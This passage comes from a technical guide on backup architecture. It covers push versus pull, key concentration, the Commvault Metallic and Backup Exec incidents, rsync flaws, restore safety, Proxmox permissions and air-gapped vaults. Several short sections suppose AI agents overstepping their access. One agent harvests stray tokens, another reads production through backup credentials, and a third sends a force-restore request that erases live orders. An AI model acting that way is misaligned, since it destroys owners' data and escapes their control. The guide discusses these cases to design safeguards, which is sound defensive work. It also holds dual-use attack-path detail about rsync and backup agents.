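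How much risk pull adds depends on how well the company protects the backup server. Suppose, for illustration, that it has 100 production servers, and that an intruder has a 2% chance each year of getting into any given one and a 0.2% chance of getting into the backup server. Under either design, the company can expect intruders to get into two production servers a year. Pull adds an average of 100 × 0.002 = 0.2 exposed servers a year, an increase of a tenth. But that added exposure comes from a break-in that exposes all 100 servers at once, about once every 500 years. If the backup server is no safer than the others, pull doubles the average.

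Read-only access can also let an intruder change other systems, because a key that can read a whole server as root can read its password files, private keys and API tokens, and some of those will allow changes elsewhere. An intruder with 100 such keys could search every server in the company for stray tokens like the one PocketOS's agent found.

An AI agent with a root shell on the backup server could also use the server's credentials to log in to production and read its data. These logins would look like ordinary backup logins. If an outside provider runs the model, whatever the agent reads also leaves the company.

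### Commvault Metallic, 2025

An online backup service concentrates keys even further, because one provider holds them for many customers. Commvault, a large backup company, runs Metallic, a service that copies customers' Microsoft 365 data, such as email and documents. It pulls the data by logging in to each customer's Microsoft 365 environment with an application secret, which is a password for a program.

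One such secret can give access to many customers' data, as the security company CrowdStrike explains. A provider registers its application once in Entra ID, Microsoft's login management system. Each customer then has a local account for the application, called a service principal, with permission to read that customer's data. The provider can log in to all of those accounts with a secret attached to the registration. Some Commvault customers instead use their own application and control its secret themselves.

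According to Commvault's *Notice* (2025), Microsoft warned the company on 20 February 2025 about an intruder in its part of Azure, Microsoft's cloud, and Commvault's investigation found that the intrusion had affected "a handful of customers". The intruder had exploited a previously unknown flaw in Commvault's web server, since catalogued as CVE-2025-3928. Somebody who already had a valid login could use the flaw to install a webshell, a small program that runs commands sent over the web. Commvault published its advisory on the flaw, *CV_2025_03_1* (2025), four days after Microsoft's warning. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on 28 April, according to the US government's record of it, NVD's *CVE-2025-3928* (2025).

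What happened to the customers' secrets is less certain. In a May update to its *Notice*, Commvault said that the intruder "may have accessed a subset of app credentials" that certain customers used for Microsoft 365. On 22 May, CISA's *Advisory Update on Cyber Threat Activity Targeting Commvault’s SaaS Cloud Application (Metallic)* also said that intruders "may have accessed client secrets", but its next sentence states as fact that this gave them unauthorised access to customers' Microsoft 365 environments. According to The Record's *Commvault clients should beware of campaign targeting cloud applications, CISA says*, a Commvault spokesperson responded that the advisory contained "no new developments". Neither CISA's advisory nor Commvault's May update identifies any email or file that the intruder read at a customer, so the theft of the secrets is best treated as suspected.

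The intruder's identity is uncertain too. Commvault and Microsoft suspected a state-backed group. An anonymous source told Defense One that it was the Chinese group Silk Typhoon (*‘Silk Typhoon’ hackers breached US corporate-cloud provider, person familiar says*, 2025). CrowdStrike describes a group it calls Murky Panda, whose activity matches Silk Typhoon's. It says the group "almost certainly" obtained an online software provider's application secret and then read emails at the provider's customers. CrowdStrike doesn't name the provider, but the description seems to fit Commvault, according to Help Net Security's *China-linked Murky Panda targets and moves laterally through cloud services*. That link is an inference.

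Commvault has consistently said that nobody gained unauthorised access to the backup data it stores. That may well be true, but customers' data could still have been at risk, because someone with a customer's application secret could read live email without opening a backup. Immutable copies would not have protected the live data. Commvault's first notice gave an assurance about "any data that Commvault protects", but its May update covered only the data that it "stores and protects".

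CISA's advice is mostly about making a stolen secret less useful:

- Accept the application's logins only from Commvault's own addresses. This works only for applications that belong to a single customer, and Microsoft charges extra for the licence.
- Replace the secrets, and do so at least every 30 days from then on. Only a limited number of customers control their own secrets and can do this.
- Watch the logs for new credentials on Commvault's service principals and for logins at unusual times.
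- Look for applications with more privileges than the business needs.

CrowdStrike also treats a session in which a backup application opens only a few items as suspicious, because the application normally reads a great many. Replacing secrets every month limits how long a thief can use an old one, but an intruder who is still inside the provider may take the new one and may also be able to log in from an approved address.

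### Borg's warning about root logins

A backup server that logs in to production as root puts the live data at risk of destruction as well as theft. Borg's SSHFS method uses such a login to back up a whole production machine. BorgBackup warns that the backup server "could cause unlimited damage to the client" and says people should use this method only if they fully trust that server.

If the shop did this, an intruder on the backup server could delete all 30 copies, empty the orders table, replace programs on the database server and create new accounts there.

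In Borg's usual push, by contrast, production encrypts the data before sending it and doesn't have to give the backup server its secrets. An attacker who controls the backup server can still delete or withhold the copies, but can't read the shop's orders or change the live database.

With SSHFS, Borg runs on the backup server, so the files arrive there in readable form. Borg can still encrypt the repository, but the backup server needs the passphrase to do so. The encryption protects the shop if somebody steals the disk or if an outside company stores the repository, but an intruder on the backup server can still read the files as they arrive.

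Borg's socat and SSH-agent methods encrypt the data on production, even though the backup server starts the job. But in BorgBackup's SSH-agent example, the backup server logs in to an account that can read the files being backed up, and it also supplies the passphrase. An intruder on the backup server could bypass Borg and copy the unencrypted files. To prevent this, production can store the passphrase itself and limit the backup server's login to a forced command that runs only a fixed backup script. The backup server can then start a backup but can't read the data.

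### Reducing what the backup server can read or damage

A read-only account, such as the shop's `backupread`, prevents the unlimited damage that BorgBackup describes. It doesn't keep the data secret, because the account exists to read it. It also can't restore files, so the shop needs another login for that. The software that enforces the read-only limit can have flaws too.

The shop relies on rrsync to confine its key to `/srv/dumps`. In August 2026 the rsync project disclosed that someone with a key restricted this way could learn what was in files outside the permitted folder. The person requesting an rsync transfer can name a file listing what to leave out, and before version 3.5.0 rrsync didn't stop them from naming a file elsewhere on the server. rsync would treat each line of that file as a name to exclude, so the person could work out the lines from the names missing from the transfer.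 A thief with the shop's key could only have tried this on files that `backupread` had permission to read. If the key had belonged to root, every file on the database server would have been at risk. This is a good reason to use an ordinary account even when a forced command limits what the key can do.

Letting the backup server read only a snapshot or an export, instead of the live files, narrows its access further. With ZFS, the shop can grant access to the part of the file system that holds the orders, but not to the server's password files and private keys. Production needs extra disk space to keep the snapshot or export until the backup server has fetched it. The permission to hold ZFS snapshots also carries a small risk for production. An intruder on the backup server could place a hold on every snapshot, which would stop the database server's clean-up job from removing them, and the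 disk might eventually fill up with old data.

Encrypting the export on production protects its contents from the backup server too. The shop's export job could encrypt each file with a public key before putting it in `/srv/dumps`, while the technician keeps the matching private key offline. An intruder on either server then can't read the old exports. But this works only if the backup server has no other way to read the database, such as a root read key that lets it open the original data.

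Encryption makes the copies larger and harder to check:

- If the shop encrypts each 10-gigabyte export separately, 30 copies take up about 300 gigabytes. Suppose that only 1% of the data changes each night. A tool that could read the exports and share unchanged data between them would need about 13 gigabytes.
- The backup server can no longer count the orders or notice that a table has disappeared. The export job could send an unencrypted summary with each file, but an intruder on production could forge it.

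The shop also has to keep the private key somewhere that survives the loss of both servers.

For the shop, a folder of exports and an ordinary read-only account are probably enough, since customer names and orders are the only sensitive data in the folder. A hospital or a bank would have more reason to encrypt on production and pay for the extra disks.

### Backup agents that listen on production

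Many commercial backup products install a program, called an agent, on each production machine. The agent waits for instructions from the backup server, accepts connections over the network, and usually has permission to read every file. A flaw in it can therefore expose production to people who have no access to the backup server.

Veritas's Backup Exec had three flaws of this kind, which the company fixed in March 2021. The agent, which helps copy files, still accepted an old login method that the product no longer used (Veritas, 2021). An attacker could use that method to get in without authorisation, then open any file or run any command with system privileges, which gave them control of the whole machine.

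Industrial Cyber's *ALPHV ransomware affiliate UNC4466 abuses weak backup installations for initial access* reports that Mandiant first saw criminals exploiting the flaws on 22 October 2022, 19 months after the fix. A ready-made attack had become public that September. In one case, an affiliate of the ALPHV ransomware gang broke into an internet-facing Windows server running Backup Exec. The intruder collected passwords, explored the network, and finally used the company's central Windows settings to switch off security software and run the ransomware. CISA (2023) added the three flaws to its list of exploited vulnerabilities the following April.

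An internet scan at the time found more than 8,500 addresses offering the Backup Exec service, though it didn't show how many still had the flaws. None of them needed to be open to the whole internet. A firewall on production should accept connections to a backup agent only from the backup server. Far fewer people can then attack the agent, but an intruder on the backup server can still reach it, so the company has to install updates on every machine that runs an agent.

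A push client doesn't need to listen for connections. The shop pulls through an SSH server, which does listen, but most Linux servers already run one for their administrators, so pulling over SSH often adds a new key but no new service.

### When production attacks the backup server

An intruder on production can also try to attack the backup server through the data it fetches, for example by exploiting a flaw in rsync.

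On 14 January 2025, CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, published *Rsync contains six vulnerabilities*. Two of the flaws allowed a malicious rsync server to write files outside the folder that the client had chosen. In a pull, the backup server is the rsync client, because it requests the files, and production is the rsync server. A compromised production machine could therefore use these flaws to write files elsewhere on the backup server.

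Both flaws involve symbolic links, which are small files that point to another location:

- **CVE-2024-12087:** rsync can receive its list of files in several parts. It checked for duplicate names within each part, but not properly across them, and it didn't properly verify symbolic links. A malicious server could send a link with the same name as a folder, and the client would then write that folder's files to wherever the link pointed.
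- **CVE-2024-12088:** The `--safe-links` option is meant to reject links that lead outside the destination. It failed to notice when a link's target contained another link, so a chain of links could still lead outside.

CERT/CC warns that an attacker could overwrite a file such as `~/.bashrc`, which contains commands that run when somebody opens a command line. An intruder who controls one of the company's 100 servers could replace the backup account's `.bashrc` the next time the backup server pulls from that server, even if the hacked server never had a login on the backup server. When a technician next opens a command line in that account, the intruder's commands would run and could copy all 100 read keys, exposing the other 99 servers.

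Red Hat's *CVE-2024-12088* classes that flaw as requiring user interaction, because the client first has to connect to the malicious server. A scheduled pull makes that connection every night with nobody present. The forced command on production doesn't protect the backup system, since an intruder with root access on production can change it.

rsync 3.4.0 fixed the six flaws, but researchers have since found others. In May 2026, rsync's maintainer, Andrew Tridgell, announced six more. As Tridgell (2026), in *rsync 3.4.3 released*, explained, one of them let a malicious server crash any client that pulled from it. That would stop the backup of the hacked machine, but it wouldn't harm the copies already in the store.

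Version 3.5.0 followed on 12 August and fixed 33 flaws (Tridgell, *rsync 3.5.0 released with fixes for 33 CVEs*, 2026). The number is large partly because of a focused audit, so it doesn't mean that rsync had become worse. One of the flaws, CVE-2026-53789, is especially serious for pulled backups. It affects the `--delete` option, which copies deletions from the source. A malicious sender could make the receiver delete files outside the intended folder, according to Red Hat's *CVE-2026-53789 rsync* (2026).

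If the company pulled with `--delete`, an intruder on one server might therefore have been able to delete older copies, or copies from other servers, without any credential for the backup store. The rsync project rated the flaw medium, but a general rating doesn't reflect that the files at risk may be a company's only backups. Red Hat released fixes for Enterprise Linux 9 and 10 on 14 September and for version 8 on 30 September. A company that waited for its normal updates could have been exposed for up to seven weeks after the flaw became public.

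These advisories describe what an attacker could do, but none reports an attack on a backup server. The evidence that criminals exploit backup agents is much stronger, because it comes from real break-ins that Mandiant investigated. Two of the January 2025 flaws, used together, let even a client with only anonymous read access run any code on a machine with an rsync server, so a company whose production machines pushed backups to such a server would also have been exposed. But an intruder on a pull server finds keys to production, which a push server that stores only encrypted copies doesn't have.

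Besides installing updates promptly and avoiding `--delete`, the company can limit the damage by giving each server's pull its own account on the backup server. The account that pulls from server 17 would hold only that server's key and could write only to a temporary folder for it. A job under a different account would then save the dated copy where the pulling account can't change it. If an intruder used server 17 to attack rsync, they would get only the key to that server, which they already controlled, and not the other 99 keys. A script can create the 100 accounts, so there is little work beyond the initial setup.

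Separate accounts don't help if an intruder gets root access to the backup server, because root can use every key. The company could split the work among ten backup servers, each with ten keys, so that one break-in would expose only ten production servers. If each backup server were as likely to be broken into as the single one, the average number of production servers exposed per year would stay the same, but they would be far less likely to all be exposed at once. The company would also have ten backup servers to keep updated, and neglecting one could easily cancel the benefit.

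## What must be trusted when data is restored?

A restore sends data in the opposite direction from a backup, so a login that works for the backup may not work for the restore. The shop's `backupread` account can't write anything, so if somebody empties the orders table, the backup server can't put back any of its 30 good copies. With a restricted push, the production server may be unable to read the old archives because its key can only add new ones.

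According to BorgBackup's manual, "the counterpart of a pull backup is a push restore". In all the manual's examples, the backup server logs in to production as root. For a full restore, it mounts production's whole file system over SSHFS and unpacks the archive into it. A simpler method streams the archive over SSH to the `tar` program on production, but loses some metadata. For restoring only some files, the manual again gives the `chroot` method, because a freshly installed system may have different user ID numbers. That method runs production's programs on the backup server, which is especially risky during a restore because somebody may have just tampered with production.

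### Three routes for the shop's orders

Suppose somebody empties the orders table at noon, and the technician wants to bring back the export from that morning.

If the backup server writes the export into production, it needs a login with write permission, but only for one folder. If that folder is otherwise empty, an intruder on the backup server can do little harm with the login until someone uses the files. But an export is often a script of database commands, and importing it runs whatever commands it contains. The technician should therefore import it through a database account that has rights only over the shop's tables.

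Alternatively, the database server could fetch the export from the backup store. In the shop's pull design, the backup server accepts no incoming connections, so the technician would have to open a port on it and give production a read credential. An intruder on production could then read every copy the credential covers.

Production servers that push to Proxmox Backup Server can restore their own backups, because the DatastoreBackup role allows it. In *Permission Role that allows backups but denies restores ?*, SRU looked for a role that allowed only backups and found none. As a workaround, SRU gave each backup a new owner as soon as it finished. But Proxmox sets the owner for a whole group of backups, and only the owner can add to the group, so the next backup would fail unless something changed the owner back. Someone replied that the role doesn't allow deleting backups anyway, and asked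 what SRU wanted to prevent. The remaining risk is that an attacker could restore old backups to steal the data in them.

The third route is to build a new database server from a clean installation. The backup server sends it the export, and the old server sends any newer data worth saving, such as that morning's payment records. The technician inspects both before the new server goes live. This takes longer and needs spare hardware or a cloud account. If the intruder controls that cloud account, the new server is no safer than the old one.

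| Route | Rights needed | Intruder on the backup server | Intruder on production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup server writes into production | A write login on production | Can supply false data and change whatever the login can write | Can alter or delete the restored data |
| Production reads from the backup store | A read credential and an open port on the backup server | Can supply false data | Can read every copy the credential covers, and alter the restored data |
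| Both deliver into a new server | Rights to create the server and redirect the website to it, plus a way to deliver files there | Can supply false data, but gets no access to the old server | Can supply false recent data, but can't reach the restored orders |

If a mistyped command or an AI agent's mistake deleted the data, restoring it to the existing server is quick and usually safe. After a break-in, it is much better to restore to a new server, because an intruder with root access to the old one can delete the restored data too.

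### Write access for one afternoon

A technician might give the backup server a permanent write login to production to make the next restore easier. That would undo the benefit of a read-only pull, because anyone who took over the backup server could change production at any time. If an organization restores data twice a year and each restore takes two hours, it needs the login for only 4 of the year's 8,760 hours.

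Some commercial products require a permanent login of this kind. Veeam's *Account Permissions* states that the account its backup server uses on Proxmox VE, Proxmox's software for running virtual machines, must have root privileges. Druva's *proxmox user permissions* requires an administrator account for the whole installation, for both backup and restore, that can create and delete virtual machines. Veeam's *Configuring User Permissions* states that since version 13.1 a company can create roles that allow only particular restore operations. These roles limit the people who use Veeam's software but don't appear to reduce the software's own access, so an intruder who took over the backup server would probably still get the root login.

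A temporary credential avoids most of this risk. For the shop, the technician could create a second account on the database server and add one line to its `authorized_keys` file:

`restrict,from="192.0.2.20",expiry-time="202612051800",command="rrsync -wo /srv/restore" ssh-ed25519 AAAA... restore`

With this line, the SSH server rejects the key after 6 p.m. on 5 December 2026. Until then, `-wo` lets the backup server write to `/srv/restore` but not read from it. Adding the line requires administrator rights on production, so an intruder on the backup server can't renew the access. BorgBackup suggests using a new key for every backup, which is easier to do for restores because they are much rarer.

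If production reads the backups itself, an administrator can set an expiry date on the Proxmox API token it uses, though by default tokens never expire. The technician could create a token with the DatastoreReader role, which allows restores, limit it to the shop's namespace, and set it to expire that evening. Until then, the token would still expose every copy in the namespace. Proxmox's client also accepts a password, which the server exchanges for a login ticket that lasts two hours. Using a password is less safe, because an intruder on production could record it as somebody types it and log in again the next day.

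A short-lived credential doesn't stop an intruder who is already on the backup server and waiting for a restore. Limiting the credential to one folder still restricts what that intruder can reach, so the credential should have both limits.

### Could someone have altered the copy?

A backup system can use a checksum, a short value calculated from the data, to detect changes to a stored copy. If ransomware on a Proxmox backup server encrypts the stored blocks, they no longer match their checksums and the restore fails. Scheduled verification jobs can find the damage sooner, but Proxmox cautions that sufficiently advanced ransomware could get around them. If the backups are unencrypted, someone with full control of the store could write a false block, calculate its checksum and change the index to use it.

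Encrypting backups on the production side makes them harder to forge, because the method Proxmox uses, AES-256 in GCM mode, also detects tampering. But that check requires the key, which the backup server doesn't have. The server checks encrypted blocks only against a CRC-32, a simple checksum designed to catch accidental damage, which an attacker can recalculate instantly. A successful verification on the server is therefore weak evidence that nobody has deliberately changed the encrypted backups. The stronger check happens only when someone restores the data with the key.

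Each kind of check fails against a different attacker:

| Check | Who could forge it |
|---|---|
| Ordinary checksum stored with the copy | Anyone who can rewrite the backup store |
| Encryption that detects tampering | Anyone with the key, including an intruder on production if the key is there |
| Signature that the backup server adds on arrival | An intruder who controls the backup server |
| Checksum that the backup server also sends elsewhere on arrival | For an old copy, someone who controls both places |

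The shop's backup server could add each export's checksum to its morning report and send the report to a mailbox that neither server can edit. If an intruder reached the backup server in December and changed November's exports, the technician would notice that they no longer matched the checksums in the mailbox.

The software that checks a copy can have flaws too. GitLab's *CVE-2023-36811* (2023) describes one in Borg that let an attacker fake whole archives. The attacker needed write access to the repository and a way to get chosen files into the victim's backups. Convincing fakes were feasible only for empty or small archives, and existing archives remained authentic. According to the advisory, the flaw could still indirectly cause the loss of backups. This is presumably because a pruning job might keep a fake archive and delete a real one.

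### Was the data already bad when the backup ran?

A matching checksum shows that the data hasn't changed since the checksum was calculated. If ransomware encrypts the shop's database at midnight and the backup server pulls it at two, the copy will pass every integrity check.

Subtle changes are more troublesome. Suppose an intruder changes a supplier's bank account number on the afternoon of 3 December, and the shop's technician discovers it on 10 December. Every export from 4 December onwards contains the false number. The export from the morning of 3 December is the last clean one, but it lacks a week of orders. The technician could restore that export, then check the later orders in the newest export and add them. This is slow, but it avoids both restoring the false number and losing the week's orders.

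In *From Backup Restoration to Minimum Viable Factory Recovery*, a review of how factories recover from ransomware, Chiu (2026) calls it "backup over-trust" to assume, without checking, that the newest available copy is clean and complete. Chiu recommends choosing a restore point by the evidence that it is clean, even if that means using an older copy. In one hypothetical example, a factory suspects that its recent backup of the software that manages production is contaminated, so it restores an older, verified one.

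This advice rests on a literature review, not a count of incidents. Chiu's searches produced 2,307 academic records. The final collection of 797 included 28 government, company and incident sources, and the paper cites 76 works. Chiu didn't read every retained record in full, but checked the sources behind the most important claims. Chiu was the only author and doesn't claim that independent reviewers would classify the sources the same way. The support for backup over-trust comes mainly from storage research and official guidance. That is enough to show that the mistake is possible and worth guarding against, but not how often it ruins a recovery.

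Chiu also recommends keeping a record of why a restore point seemed trustworthy, including its source, the checks for compromise and the test results. For the shop, this could be a page listing when the intruder first appeared in the logs, which export came before that, and how many orders that export contains. The page would also help whoever has to explain the lost week to customers.

### Could the restore bring the intruder back?

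Restoring an authentic copy with correct data can still let an intruder back in. If the shop restores its whole database server from a backup made after the break-in, it may also restore the intruder's SSH key, a hidden account or a scheduled job that downloads malicious software.

A backup from before the break-in doesn't contain anything the intruder changed, but it has old passwords and old software. Suppose an intruder stole the administrator's password on 3 December and the technician changed it on 10 December. Restoring the server from a 2 December backup brings the stolen password back into use. If the technician has since fixed the flaw that let the intruder in, restoring the backup also undoes that fix. The restored server should stay off the network until the technician has replaced its passwords, keys and API tokens and installed the updates.

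Chiu calls a broader version of this problem "identity trust collapse", in which a company can no longer tell which accounts and administrators' computers are safe. Chiu recommends establishing a small set of trusted accounts and computers before restoring the systems that depend on them. Public sources gave only weak support for "reinfection during recovery", so Chiu left it out of the main list of failures. The support may be weak because companies rarely publish such details.

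Restoring only the data reduces the risk. The shop can install the operating system and database software from their official sources, then import just the orders and customer records. An export of these tables won't contain the intruder's SSH key, but it may contain an account the intruder created on the shop's website, or malicious code in a product description, so the technician has to check it.

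### Where the decryption key must survive

Encrypted backups can't be restored if the only copy of the key was on the wiped machine. By default, Proxmox's client keeps its encryption key in the home directory of the user who runs the backup. A backup of the entire machine would include the key file, but opening that backup would require the key.

Proxmox offers a master key to solve this:

1. The technician creates a pair of keys. The public one goes on the production server and the private one goes somewhere safe.
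2. At each backup, the client uses the public key to encrypt a copy of the ordinary encryption key, and stores that copy with the backup.
3. After a disaster, the technician downloads the small file containing the encrypted key, which requires no other key.
4. The technician opens it with the private master key and its password, and can then decrypt the backup.

The production server never needs the private master key, so wiping the server can't destroy it. Proxmox recommends keeping the key in a password manager for quick access, with another copy on a USB drive in a secure place and perhaps a third on paper in a safe. Proxmox's software can print the key as a QR code. *Questions about encryption*, a thread on Proxmox's forum, contains similar advice about the ordinary key, such as keeping it on a trusted machine other than the one being backed up.

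A password manager helps only if people can still open it after the disaster. If the shop hosts its password manager on the database server, or employees log in to it through an account that a production administrator can delete, the key could be lost along with the data. The paper copy is slower to use but doesn't depend on any server. At least two people should know where it is and be able to find the password that unlocks it.

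Pull changes which machine needs the encryption key. If the backup server encrypts the copies itself, wiping the production server doesn't destroy the key, but a fire at the backup server might. An off-site copy of the repository would then survive but be unreadable. If the backup server breaks but its disks survive, Proxmox's recovery tool can extract files without a running server, though it also needs the key if the backups are encrypted.

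### Restores that overwrite live data

Suppose the technician restores the shop's 2 a.m. copy over the live database at 3 p.m. Even if the restore works, the shop loses 13 hours of orders. If the copy is damaged, the shop may lose the older data too.

Some tools remove the live system before they copy any data. According to Veeam's *Entire VM Restore*, when an administrator restores a Proxmox VE virtual machine to its original location, the software first powers off and removes the existing machine. It then creates empty disks and fills them from the backup, so the original would already be gone if the transfer failed halfway.

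Proxmox's own tools can also overwrite a machine. *qmrestore* lists a `--force` option that permits this. The thread *Restore from PBS backup to a new VM instead of overwritting current* describes a user who wanted the old and new versions side by side but found only a restore button in the web interface, with the warning "This will permanently erase current VM data". Responding to gtrovato (2022) in *restore doesnt work*, a Proxmox employee said that overwriting is possible only from the machine's own backup window. The list of backups under the storage offers the safer option of creating another machine under a new number.

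Proxmox's manual advises administrators who are testing a backup to restore it to a new virtual machine, not over the current one. The advice also holds in an emergency, because the live machine may contain orders newer than the backup and evidence of how the intruder got in. The technician can compare the two machines, copy over what is missing and switch the website to the new one only when it works. This requires enough free disk space for both.

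The restored machine also has the same network addresses as the original, so a reply to tjk in *Restore VM to new VM?* advises against running both at once. The `--unique` option gives the new machine a different hardware address, but the machine's settings may still contain the original's IP address. Starting it on an isolated network avoids the address conflict and also keeps a restored copy of the shop's website from emailing customers or charging their cards again.

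### AI agents that can start restores

An AI agent that can restore a backup over an existing machine can delete live data, even if its owner has withheld every permission with "delete" in the name. A forum user in *Proxmox API for restoration of a vm backup-archive* worked out the single API request needed, which names the machine, the backup and the storage, and sets `force` to 1. An agent told to "put the orders back as they were this morning" could easily send that request and erase the orders placed that afternoon.

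Ordinary automation has already caused this kind of accident. In *VM Entire Restore API Problem*, Cetiner describes trying to restore a virtual machine under a new name through Veeam's API while keeping the original. The restore completed, but it overwrote the original. Cetiner then found that the quick rollback setting apparently had to be off. An agent writing a request from the same documentation could make the same mistake.

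The shop could still let an agent do most of a restore. Instead of a Proxmox administrator's token, the technician could give the agent access to a small script that accepts only a backup date. The script would always choose an unused machine number, never send `force`, keep the new machine off the network and allow no more than two such machines at a time, so that repeated attempts can't fill the disk. Both the script and the token would have to stay on a machine that the agent doesn't administer. The agent could then get a summary of the restored orders from the script, compare it with the live database and report the differences, and a person would decide whether to switch over.

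### Restore tests

Successful backup jobs and integrity checks don't guarantee a working restore. Lacunza (2021), in *PBS backup/restore issue*, kept getting broken virtual machines back from Proxmox Backup Server, although verification of the stored data ended with "All OK". In another message in the same thread, restoring one backup to two storage pools produced different disk contents, both wrong. The message suggests a bad interaction between the storage system and the restore software. If that is right, the stored copy may have been fine, and no check of the backup store would have revealed the problem.

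Another user, jasonsansone, reported in May 2021 that every backup had passed verification, but a restore stopped at once because a block had the wrong checksum. Two complaints from forums and mailing lists don't show how common such failures are, but either user would have been in serious trouble if they had first tried to restore after a real disaster.

Proxmox recommends frequently restoring backups and starting the restored machines, preferably automatically. If that is impractical, it suggests restoring random samples every week or month. The shop's test should also check the contents, as Grigorev's nightly test restore does.

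Testing a restore doesn't always require a full copy, which can take hours for a large machine. The guide *Run VM without restoring / directly from backup*, which a user posted on Proxmox's forum, describes starting a machine straight from the backup store. Proxmox's client presents the backed-up disk as read-only, and a new disk image stores any changes the test machine makes, so the test changes neither the backup nor the live machine. But because the test never copies the whole disk to its final storage, it might have missed the fault that Lacunza encountered.

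Under a pull design, restore tests don't need write access to production, because the backup server can send copies to a separate test machine. That machine may be running an intruder's software, so it should have no network connection to production and no login on the backup server. It also contains real customer data, which the technician should delete after the test.

At least once a year, the shop should practise restoring its data without using anything stored on the database server. The technician would start with an empty machine, fetch the decryption key from the safe, create the temporary credential and restore the latest export. The technician would also record how long this takes, so that the owner knows how many hours the shop would be closed after a real loss. If the technician has to look up a password on the database server, the recovery procedure has a fault that a checksum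 would not reveal.

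## How can push and pull be combined, and what does each design survive?

Production can push its backups to one store, and a second, isolated store can then pull copies from the first. Production has no login on the second store, so it cannot reach the copies there, and neither store has a login on production.

*Hardening Proxmox Backup Server*, a guide on the Lawrence Systems forum, recommends that people who have been using Proxmox's superuser account for everything instead create an ordinary user, give production a token that can only add copies, and set up a pull to another server.

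### Two Proxmox servers and a nightly pull

Suppose the shop runs Proxmox Backup Server on one machine in its office and on another at the owner's house. A night could go like this:

1. At 2:00, the database server encrypts a new backup and pushes it to the office server, using a token that can't delete anything.
2. At 4:00, the house server logs in to the office server and copies any new snapshots.
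3. Each backup server prunes its own copies. The house server also keeps one copy a month for a year.

The 4:00 transfer is a sync job. To set it up, the technician registers the office server as a "remote" on the house server, entering the office server's address, a user name, a password and the certificate fingerprint. That user needs the DatastoreReader role on the office server, which allows reading but not adding or deleting. The DatastoreBackup role would be the wrong choice, because it would let the house server see only the snapshots that user owns, and the database server's token owns the shop's snapshots.

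Choosing the wrong role might not produce an error. In an example from Proxmox's manual, a sync job finds no backups, logs "no new data to pull", and ends with "TASK OK". The technician should check the date of the newest snapshot at the house instead of relying on the job's status. This would also help if the sync job uses the `verified-only` option, which copies only snapshots that have passed an integrity check on the office server. If those integrity checks stop running, new snapshots stop reaching the house, and the date of the newest one there would reveal the problem.

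The copies at the house are also older. If an intruder destroys the database server and the office server at 3:59, the house server's newest copy is from 2:00 the previous morning, almost 26 hours earlier. Proxmox's example job runs only on Wednesdays, which could leave the shop with a copy just over a week old.

### Pushing the off-site copy instead

Proxmox servers could originally only pull from each other. Proxmox (2024) added push sync jobs in version 3.3, released that November, for cases where the off-site server can't open a connection to the office. Office routers usually block incoming connections, and some internet providers don't give customers an address that outsiders can reach. In either case, the office server has to make the connection. Tuxis' *Setup PUSH-sync on Proxmox Backup Server*, a hosting provider's guide for its customers, presents push as the easier way to get local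 backups off site.

Pull lets the off-site firewall reject every incoming connection, which is a good reason to prefer it if you control that firewall. The office then has to accept incoming connections, but only from the house server's address.

The two directions need different privileges:

| | Pull sync | Push sync |
|---|---|---|
| Server that runs the job and stores the other's password | Off-site | Office |
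| Job's privileges on the remote | Remote.Read | Remote.Audit and Remote.DatastoreBackup |
| Job's privileges on the local store | Datastore.Backup, plus Datastore.Modify if somebody else will own the copies | Datastore.Read and Datastore.Audit, or Datastore.Backup for snapshots it owns |
| Suitable role for the login on the other server | DatastoreReader | DatastoreBackup |

In a push sync, the privileges that begin with "Remote" limit ordinary users of the office server. They don't limit an intruder with root access there, who can take the stored password and contact the off-site server directly. Only the role that the off-site server gives that password's account can stop the intruder from deleting copies.

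Tuxis sensibly recommends tokens with as few rights as possible on both servers. But its list of permissions, taken from Proxmox's manual, includes Remote.DatastorePrune and Remote.DatastoreModify. A push job needs these only to remove snapshots or namespaces that no longer exist on the source. Proxmox warns that Remote.DatastoreModify lets a job remove entire namespaces on the other server, no matter who owns them. The shop should leave both privileges out.

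A restricted push sync is an append-only push between two backup servers. It protects the off-site copies as long as the off-site server enforces the restriction, but the office still has a login there.

Pushing to a hosting company also means trusting it with the data, unless the copies are encrypted. According to Proxmox's *Roadmap*, push jobs in version 4.2, released in April 2026, and later can encrypt snapshots before sending them. This helps if production didn't already encrypt them, but the technician must then keep a copy of the key outside the office.

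Proxmox can also sync to a removable disk. The job starts when the technician mounts the disk. It can unmount the disk afterwards so the technician can take it away. An intruder with root access to the server could erase the disk while it is connected, so the shop should alternate between at least two disks and never connect more than one at a time.

### A vault that opens its own network link

Some large companies keep their second store in a "vault", which is cut off from the network except during transfers. Oracle sells one for its databases, built from two of its Recovery Appliances, which are machines that store database backups. One appliance is on the production side and the other is in the vault. Oracle's *Configuring Replication with a Virtual Air Gap* describes how they exchange data:

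1. An administrator links the appliances and closes the vault's replication network, the connection that carries the copies.
2. At a chosen time, the vault opens that network for a limited period, which is 60 minutes by default.
3. A program on the production-side appliance notices that the vault is available and resumes sending backups.
4. When the time runs out, the vault closes the network and the production-side appliance pauses.

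The vault controls the connection and therefore when the transfer can happen, but this is still a push because the production-side appliance sends the data.

Oracle, which added the feature in October 2025, describes a vault that opens at random times. An intruder elsewhere on the network would struggle to guess when to attack. But an intruder who controls the production-side appliance doesn't need to guess, because that appliance constantly checks whether the vault is open. The safety of the copies then depends on what the vault lets the appliance do.

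The vault's management network, which administrators use to control it, stays open. If production could reach that network, closing the replication link would help little. Oracle lets customers require approval from several people before anyone opens the link indefinitely or closes it.

Dell sells a similar vault and says its firewall opens one port for the transfer, then closes it when the transfer finishes. Dell emphasises that the vault accepts only replication traffic, even while the connection is open, and that its management controls are never reachable from production. These restrictions probably matter more than the short opening time, since an intruder who has been on the network for weeks can wait for the next transfer.

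### Inuksuk, a backup server that root can't erase

Isolating a backup server doesn't protect its copies from someone who gets root access to it anyway. *TEE-aided Write Protection Against Privileged Data Tampering* (Zhao and Mannan, 2019) describes Inuksuk, a system designed to protect the copies even then. In its network version, people save files on an ordinary storage server, and the Inuksuk server periodically copies the new and changed ones. It stores the copies on a drive that rejects all writes without a password that no person knows.

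The server adds files in four steps:

1. A processor feature suspends the operating system, including any malicious software running in it, and starts a small copying program.
2. A security chip checks that nobody has changed the program, then releases the drive's password to it.
3. The program unlocks the drive and saves each changed file as a new version. It doesn't copy deletions.
4. The program locks the drive again, and the operating system resumes.

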